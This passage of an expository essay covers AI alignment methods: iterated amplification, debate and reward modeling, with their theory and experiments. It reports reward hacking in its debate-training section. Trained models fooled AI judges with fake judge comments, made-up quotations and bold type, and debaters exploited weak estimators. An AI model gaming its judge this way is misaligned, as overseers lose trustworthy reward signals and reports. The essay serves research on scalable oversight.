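$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

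To find where an item is after 64 shuffles, H asks where it is after 32, and then where an item in that position would be after another 32. Each of those questions splits in the same way. Halving 64 six times leaves questions about single shuffles, which H can look up directly. Odd numbers need one extra look-up, so 13 shuffles become 6, 6 and 1.

Someone who followed these rules down to single shuffles would make $2^6 = 64$ look-ups, as many as by going one shuffle at a time. The halving helps because the training loop splits each question only once. When X can already do 32 shuffles, two calls to X produce a training example for 64.

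Mistakes also build up. Suppose X got two shuffles right 99% of the time and every later stage copied its target perfectly. An answer about 64 shuffles depends on 32 answers about two shuffles, so X would get it right only about $0.99^{32}$, or 72%, of the time. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, but X would probably make more mistakes on vaguer questions, and those mistakes would carry over to the next level.

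### What the experiments tested

The other four tasks were also puzzles with exact answers: finding the value of a variable at the end of a chain of assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of the tree that a point belongs to. X's architecture closely followed the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards size 64, increasing whenever X's accuracy reached 85%.

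Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than ordinary training, and it needed much less of the expert's time. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required consulting H between 6,000 times (for the variables) and 24,000 times (for the distances). X still trained on a very large number of examples, but H′ and X generated them, which took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

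In these experiments, H was a hand-coded algorithm, not a person, and it split the puzzles by rules like the ones above. The experiments show that a network can learn stably from answers it helped to produce, without anyone giving it correct answers to the full questions. This was not obvious beforehand, because the target changes as X improves. However, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", a question that the research non-profit Ought studied with human participants.

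They also pointed out that the training questions have to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask. These are easy to list for shuffles, but nobody could list them in advance for a transit system, and choosing a good set of questions would be part of the designer's job.

### Humans consulting HCH

The ideal behind the method is older than the experiments. In January 2016 Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In symbols,

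$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH}),$$

where the right-hand side is the answer that H gives to $Q$ when H can put further questions to HCH. Christiano considered it the best precise definition then available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

One problem is that HCH appears on both sides of the equation. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree never answers any of them. He has to ask only smaller questions and answer the smallest himself. Otherwise the equation may have several solutions, some of them bad. For example, somebody would have to rule out a solution in which HCH returns a message so persuasive that everyone who reads it returns the same message.

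It is also unclear how much such a tree could do. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day and ten questions to ask, could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. That would add up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. A sceptic replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. The tree also cannot make up for missing evidence by thinking more, so no number of Hughs could forecast chaotic weather far ahead from a few measurements.

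These doubts have nothing to do with neural networks, and they would be the same if the tree consisted of real people. A separate question is whether a trained network would come close to the ideal. Christiano's answer was an argument by induction, which begins with something aligned and has to show that each turn of the loop keeps it so. It needs three assumptions:

- A team made of aligned parts is itself aligned.
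- Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a more expensive system, preserves alignment if the team is smart enough compared with the model it trains.
- Amplification keeps the team that smart.

Christiano expected nearly all of the difficulty to end up in either amplification or distillation.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky set out his objections in a long online comment in 2018, warning that he was partly guessing at Christiano's position. Christiano replied, and much of their exchange is about distillation.

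Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent gives people the behaviour they train for. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures can fail on pictures with almost invisible alterations. He expected similar "weird squiggles" in a network that imitates an aligned team, and he thought a powerful system would keep creating the unusual situations that expose them. Christiano agreed that a model trained only on normal inputs could fail on strange ones, but he planned to keep training on whatever strange inputs the system produced. He wanted a model that never makes an irreversible mistake, even in the laboratory. Such a model could leave a wide safety margin and wouldn't have to copy the team exactly. Another participant objected that an AI that does something as large as preventing a nuclear war makes many small decisions, and if they are all wrong in the same direction, avoiding catastrophe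 is no longer a separate, easier part of the job.

They also disagreed about how long it would take to get such a complicated method working. Yudkowsky did not believe that about six months of extra work would be enough to stabilise it. He compared it to generative adversarial networks, which are trained against each other and are notoriously unstable. Christiano replied that, according to their inventor, those networks had worked on the night he thought of them. More importantly, he said, researchers could practise beforehand on small systems whose failures do no harm. He compared alignment to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort at first but then keeps working at higher security settings. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment was like this, and believed Yudkowsky put the chance at less than one in ten.

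Yudkowsky's objection to the starting point is harder to answer. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years, so the first model in the chain already has to be very smart, with only gradient descent to align it. Christiano agreed that the model trained by gradient descent has to work, but thought it could because the overseer would never be far behind the system being trained. He also thought that training an AI to accept correction is more like breeding animals for docility than like human evolution, in which nobody was trying to control what humans would want. The 2018 experiments don't help settle this, because they began with a random network and a fixed algorithm, neither of which has aims.

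Another reader found a gap in the induction. Christiano wanted the team to check each new model for dangerous behaviour, but training only makes the team good on average, so it could still miss the flaw in the one model that matters. Christiano replied that about half of the team's training questions would be about the current model, so failing on those would lower its average performance. He also paid for objections, and his *Prize for probable problems* awarded $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.

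Two of Yudkowsky's objections would stand even if networks copied their teachers perfectly. First, he thought deference was unnatural for a mind. A mind might learn to act as if 51 were prime, but that belief would be hard to maintain as the mind grew smarter and examined its own reasoning, and he expected the same of a willingness to defer. Second, he objected to judging thought in small pieces, because some of what makes people intelligent is never put into words. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but cannot learn from playing it lacks part of general intelligence. He also argued that overseers who could tell which small steps add up to aligned intelligence would know enough to build it directly.

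Christiano independently came to a related worry about learning. In 2016 he thought learning might happen inside the tree. The difficulty appears when a system has to learn to translate from a huge collection of examples. The tree could divide the collection in two, but what it learned from each half would be too large for the model to memorise and too laborious to work out again whenever the model needed it. Until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like amplification would work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions.

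### Amplification with language models

*Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which the San Francisco company Deep Cogito had trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Amplification means letting the model use more computation on a question, for example by reasoning at length, checking its answer or trying several times. Distillation then trains the model to get the same result without the extra work. The largest model in Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) had 671 billion parameters and matched the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with 60% shorter reasoning. The company kept the loop of amplification and distillation but left out H, the person who splits the questions.

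*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) is closer to the original. A weak model comments on a strong model's answers, and the strong model is trained to match, without seeing the comments, the output it produces when it can see them. The weak model plays H's role, although it comments on answers instead of splitting questions. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to split questions and uses the subquestions to help train another model to reason. But its training data include the correct answer to every question, and Christiano wanted to train models without such answers.

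Other researchers build the tree without the imitation. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model can open a fresh context for a subproblem, solve it there and pass back only the answer, much as one Hugh answers another. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce recursive language models, deeper recursion lowered accuracy and slowed the answers. With two levels of calls, one model spent 741 seconds on a question about how often a label occurred. Some calls also made up facts instead of searching the text they were given. This is only weak evidence against HCH, because a tree of careful people might do much better, but it fits the way mistakes build up in the shuffling task.

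In an early application of iterated amplification to language models, Wu et al. at OpenAI trained a model in 2021 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had one for the entire book, so people could judge the steps without reading everything. A fixed rule divided up the text, so nobody had to discover a good way to split the task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) groups this work with amplification and proposes a different method for tasks that don't divide easily. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it "remains open" which tasks divide usefully.

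### Do reasoning models train by amplification?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and some people regard training on the products of that reasoning as a form of amplification. The essayist Gwern, in a remark that Willison (2025) reposted, argued that much of the point of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, was to produce training data for the next one. If o1 eventually reaches the right answer, OpenAI can cut the dead ends from its chain of thought and train the next model on what remains.

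AlphaGo Zero is the precedent for iterated amplification as a training method. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how a network repeatedly guided a search for good Go moves and then trained on the results of the search and the finished games. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks the same process could greatly improve language models, though he says it is "not at all clear whether this would work".

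Christiano and colleagues noted that amplification resembles AlphaGo Zero but lacks its external objective. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas the only standard for a good answer in amplification is H's way of splitting questions and combining the results. Most training of reasoning models is like AlphaGo Zero in this respect, because a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-improvement as most powerful where such checks are easy to run. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, likewise limits the early successes of amplification to tasks like mathematics and coding. It also cites the 2018 experiments as a minor success in self-improvement "for general intelligence", which overstates their scope, since they covered only five puzzles.

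Some methods don't need known correct answers. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model reasons about a question twice and is then trained to make its immediate answer match the decisions it reached after reasoning, without labels or a stronger teacher. Deep Cogito also uses its method in fields without checkable answers. Both methods count as amplification in Christiano's broad sense, which requires only a way to make an agent more capable and a way to train a faster agent on the results. He has said that the human isn't essential, and that the process might start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead.

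Even so, the safety argument needs an aligned starting point or an amplification step that supplies one. A model that only thinks for longer and learns to imitate its own conclusions has neither, and if its aims are bad, it will presumably learn to pursue them faster. This loop can fairly be described as amplification, but the success of reasoning models is evidence that it raises capability and hardly any evidence that it preserves alignment.

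### The labels in 2019

At the end of 2019, iterated amplification was a hybrid programme. Its method was theory-first, at least on safety, because the case for it rested on HCH, the induction and imagined examples. Its target was ML-grounded. Although HCH is an ideal, Christiano used it to work out what a trained network might become, and he has described amplification as the kind of training that comes most naturally with current machine learning. On the evidence test, the programme had no results before 2018, and from then on it had results from networks trained on puzzles.

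Whether iterated amplification counts as ML-grounded depends on which document is classified. The 2018 paper reports what trained networks learned, so it is ML-grounded by all three tests. The 2016 essay on HCH contains no experiment and would make sense to a reader who had never heard of neural networks. Christiano has said that he introduced HCH mostly as "an analysis tool", and most of the analysis is in blog posts and comment threads. Someone who counted only formal papers would therefore classify amplification as machine learning and miss most of the argument for it.

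## Does debate rest on a theorem or on experiments?

In iterated amplification, a person has to split hard questions into useful parts. Debate leaves that work to two AI systems, which argue against each other before a judge who may know far less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, which contains both a theorem and an experiment.

### The game

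1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge might be told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. Debate is a training method, so after training the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

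Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full answer would weigh every point for and against every destination, but a debate follows only one line of argument. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through without losing. If both sides play well, that one line is evidence about all the others, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger from the score of a single game.

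Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. They hoped that, if it is true, honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters, gradient descent could find this strategy, and the debaters would be about as capable as AI trained without any safety measures.

### From P to PSPACE

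The theorem belongs to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that such an algorithm can check, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, solving a large sudoku grid may take very long, but checking a solution is quick. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes P and NP, as well as questions such as who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

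Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$, which can answer questions in P on its own. If Alice first offers a proof $x$, the judge can settle questions in NP, because Alice wins whenever there is an $x$ that $H$ accepts. If Bob may then reply with $y$, Alice needs an $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further move takes the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the formulas below, $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$" and $\forall y$ means "for every $y$".

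| Moves | Alice wins if | Class | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | Imitating correct answers |
| 1 | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | Games with two moves |
| Polynomially many | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof takes two sentences because it relies on a textbook result that quantified Boolean formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. Complexity theorists had studied arguments between all-powerful players since 1981. The new idea was to treat the players as AI systems in training and the judge as a person.

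Counting primes shows how much work a debate can save the judge. There are 82,025 primes below $2^{20}$, or about a million. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one primality check, instead of about a million primality checks. If all of Alice's counts are correct, Bob has no wrong count to point to.

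### What the theorem assumes

Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains. In the theorem he can know this because both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and it allows a different judge to be chosen for each problem, but nobody can choose how people judge in this way. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

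"AI Safety via Debate" suggests that above some standard of judging, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate, but it leaves open whether people meet that standard. One reason for doubt is that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Training might also go in circles. Both debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then lose to one that starts lying again. The theorem is about the best strategies in a game, so it can't show that training will find them.

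### The MNIST experiment

The experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only four or six of its non-black pixels. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. One debater had to defend the correct digit and the other a wrong one. Both named their digits and then took turns revealing pixels. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

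With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% with debate, and with four it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Part of the increase came from the judge having to choose between only two digits in the debates, rather than among ten on the random pixels. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any mistake. The honest side still had an advantage in that version, but a much smaller one, winning 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

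The judge was the only trained network in the experiment. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to evaluate the results. This was a reasonable way to approximate perfect play, but it left open whether debaters trained by gradient descent would learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues also let the debaters see more than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning, which is the advantage that matters for advanced AI.

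### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they regarded the two as approximately equivalent. PSPACE can be defined using either games of polynomial length or recursion of polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the first and amplification to the second, so in theory the two methods should be able to handle similar problems.

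Amplification and debate differ mainly in who finds the weak points in an answer. In amplification, a model learns to ask the subquestions a person would ask, while in debate an opponent learns to find whatever damages the answer most, including flaws that no person would have thought to ask about. Debates can also be shorter. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best one in two moves, because one debater names a place and the other wins by naming a better one. Amplification has to narrow the list down in several rounds. Debate's advantage disappears if the questioner in amplification also trains as an opponent, and Irving and colleagues expected people to combine the methods.

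### Obfuscated arguments

Debate's central claim can fail when debaters have limited computing power. Suppose a number $x$ is the product of two very large primes, and Alice says that $x$ is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test and learn that she is wrong. Alice defends her claim by dividing the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ranges and saying of each range that it contains no factor of $x$. At least one of these statements is false, but to find it Bob would have to factor $x$, and a widely used encryption system depends on that being hard. Bob therefore cannot refute Alice even though he knows she is wrong. Alice doesn't know which statement is false either, and she doesn't need to know in order to lie.

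This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose naturally in experiments. Since 2020, theorists have mostly tried to replace the all-powerful debaters of the 2018 proposal with more realistic ones.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a contract that runs to hundreds of pages. The protocols also allow for judgements that vary at random, which solves a problem for which Irving and colleagues had no natural protocol in 2018. In a simulation with random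 events, a liar could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very improbable result.

The drawback is that debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a computer program, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. In the 2018 game, debaters only had to explain the part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol lets debaters focus on one part of a claim again, and gives them different roles. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim that she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns rewards by being right about the direction of Bob's errors.

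Suppose Alice makes ten statements about where $x$ has no factors. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the flaw again in the next round, it is off by about 0.01. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many subclaims slightly. Honest debaters therefore need stable arguments, which small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

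$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\epsilon.$$

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho = 4$. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one mistake overturns the claim, so $\rho = 50$. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

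The way the paper's first version defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error. Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) she wrote that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was more excited about experiments than about further pure theory. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

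### The theory in 2026

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (February 2026) measured how much human attention a debate needs by counting the bits the judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with $s$ simple logical steps, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. More generally, for any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Earlier theory had not counted the judge's reading, but this model again assumes all-powerful debaters.

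*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same problems as prover-estimator debate. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too unstable, she loses. Otherwise he draws one of her subclaims at random, using probabilities that he can calculate efficiently, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice is lying, he catches her with a probability of at least $1/\rho^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so over 300 debates he would catch her at least once with a probability of about 99%. If every claim rested on 99 studies, checking everything would mean judging $99^3$, or 970,299, claims.

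Honesty is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee covers each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using verdicts but no information about how people reach them. All the earlier theory they describe treats judgement this way, so extending debate to more problems will require a different model of the judge.

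*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the focus on identifying the answers a judge can certify. It argues that any study of scalable oversight should centre on learning, which the 2018 theorem left out.

### Debates between language models

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debates in ordinary language, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, called for experiments with people. Many of the early studies used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Parrish et al. found in 2022 that short debates between people did not significantly help judges. In 2023, Michael et al. found that debates helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan et al. found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, both people and models, who could not see the passage. Kenton et al. (2024) tested model judges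 on mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from the judges, and got smaller and more mixed gains. Some of the success with hidden passages may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence, and we can learn little from that about whether debate helps people judge reasoning that is too hard for them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that sees everything. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues, debate improved a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge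 at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairings, their account of when debate helps is a promising hypothesis.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known questions about science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The rise after debate is encouraging, but judges chose between only two statements, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Judges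 also seemed to do better on related questions that the debate had not covered, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this was not quite statistically significant. When similar judges discussed a question in a group, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. This suggests that lies are sometimes easier to defend than the truth, at least before such judges.

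### Training the debaters

These studies mostly tested models that were already trained, although the 2018 proposal was about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters with reinforcement learning. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In the debate version, the first model also trained to criticize its own solutions, and the judge saw the criticism before deciding. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

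Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain because on tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

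In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless some such rule restricts the players. Even with a limit, the critic learned to nitpick, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. A rebuttal from the first model helped in that case, but not in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

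Other training studies also had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells et al., in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* selected the best of many attempts, as a substitute for training that needs less compute. Adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

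Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the 2025 prover-estimator protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, small language models, starting with one of about a billion parameters, debated QuALITY questions, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Training failed, with the models either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into debates that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training can fail to reach a game's equilibrium even when that equilibrium rewards honesty, and that scale is not the only problem. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because such small models may be unable to split a long story into sensible subclaims. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory its reward comes from its contest with the prover.

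### Did the theory change the experiments?

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the goal of the complexity models as helping researchers reason productively about how to design debate protocols. Experimenters took up the 2018 proposal. Bowman (2023) called debate between AIs with a human moderator his group's main agenda for scalable oversight, in slides that cited both the 2018 paper and Barnes's work on obfuscation.

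Experimenters have made much less use of the later protocols. Elasky and colleagues distinguish their method from doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led much of the later theory, co-wrote the DeepMind training study, but its debates consist of a solution, a criticism and sometimes a rebuttal, without splitting claims into subclaims or assigning probabilities to them. The word limit, the rule that made training work, came from early runs and not from the theory. Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that prover-estimator debate, exactly as written, might be too restrictive for practical training, and suggested testing its main features instead.

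The DeepMind study also lacked part of the advantage that debate has in theory, where the judge only needs to check the disputed step. Its judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. A judge who learned of the flaw might therefore still have to solve the whole problem.

Experiments have influenced the theory more clearly. Obfuscated arguments turned up in practice, and theorists then spent years on proofs to deal with them. Li and colleagues also prefer their stronger form of equilibrium partly because they expect it to be easier to train. But most of the theory still treats the judge's verdicts as correct by definition, so it doesn't account for a judge who is swayed by bold type, which was the main way debate failed in the training experiments.

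Juries are an exception. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might do better than one, and in 2026 Voudouris et al. argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could protect against systematic errors. Carro and colleagues then tested the idea. In their best result, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges helped significantly.

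### Labelling debate

At the end of 2019, debate was a hybrid programme. Its target was ML-grounded, because it proposed to train neural networks through self-play, and many of the worries about it concerned such training. Its method was mainly theory-first, because the case for debating hard questions came from the theorem and from thought experiments. The evidence consisted of the theorem and a toy experiment on MNIST, which could count as a result from a trained network because the judge was trained, although the debaters were not.

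Neither the theorem nor the experiment established that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The theorem gave researchers a reason to test this claim, and since 2020 they have found settings where it seems to hold and others where it fails.

The later papers are easier to label than the programme as a whole. The papers on doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and query complexity prove theorems about idealised debaters, so they are theory-first by all three tests, even though the work is meant to improve the training of real systems. The studies by Kenton et al., Elasky et al. and Guan et al. are ML-grounded by all three. The 2018 paper contains both debate's main theoretical argument and its first experiment, which for amplification are in separate papers, so its label depends on the rule used.

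## Does reward modeling belong with the hybrids at all?

Debate began with a theorem, and researchers started training debaters only years later. Reward modeling developed in the opposite order. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to predict which behaviour people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training another system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried this on video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which contains no theorems.

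"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presents a method for training agents on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot easily define or demonstrate it. For example, it is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors. A person could score the robot's behaviour directly, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch.

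### Learning from comparisons

Three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to get as much reward as it can from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far.

The third process needs a link between rewards and choices. Let $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

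$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_1}}{e^{\hat{R}_1} + e^{\hat{R}_2}}.$$

If the predicted rewards are 2 and 1, this is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. If the person picks the second clip, gradient descent raises that clip's predicted reward and lowers the other's. The probability formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, and chess rating systems predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

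People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the 73% to $0.9 \times 73\% + 5\%$, or about 71%, and caps predictions at 95%. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

### The 2017 experiments

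On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game learned a good deal in most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm.

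The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. For an Atari game, about five hours of labelling would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The method worked badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent had begun to behave in ways that nobody had judged. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

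Others had already combined reinforcement learning with human preferences, and Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as scaling this up to deep learning. They noted that their set-up could count as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. But their method does not use the theory of these games, and they drew their conclusions from experiments.

### Recursive reward modeling

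This method fails when people cannot judge the outcome, for instance because it is machine code or because a new gene may take years to affect an ecosystem. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed applying reward modeling recursively to such tasks. A person first trains an agent $A_1$ by ordinary reward modeling. $A_1$ then helps the person judge the behaviour of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which helps with $A_3$, and so on.

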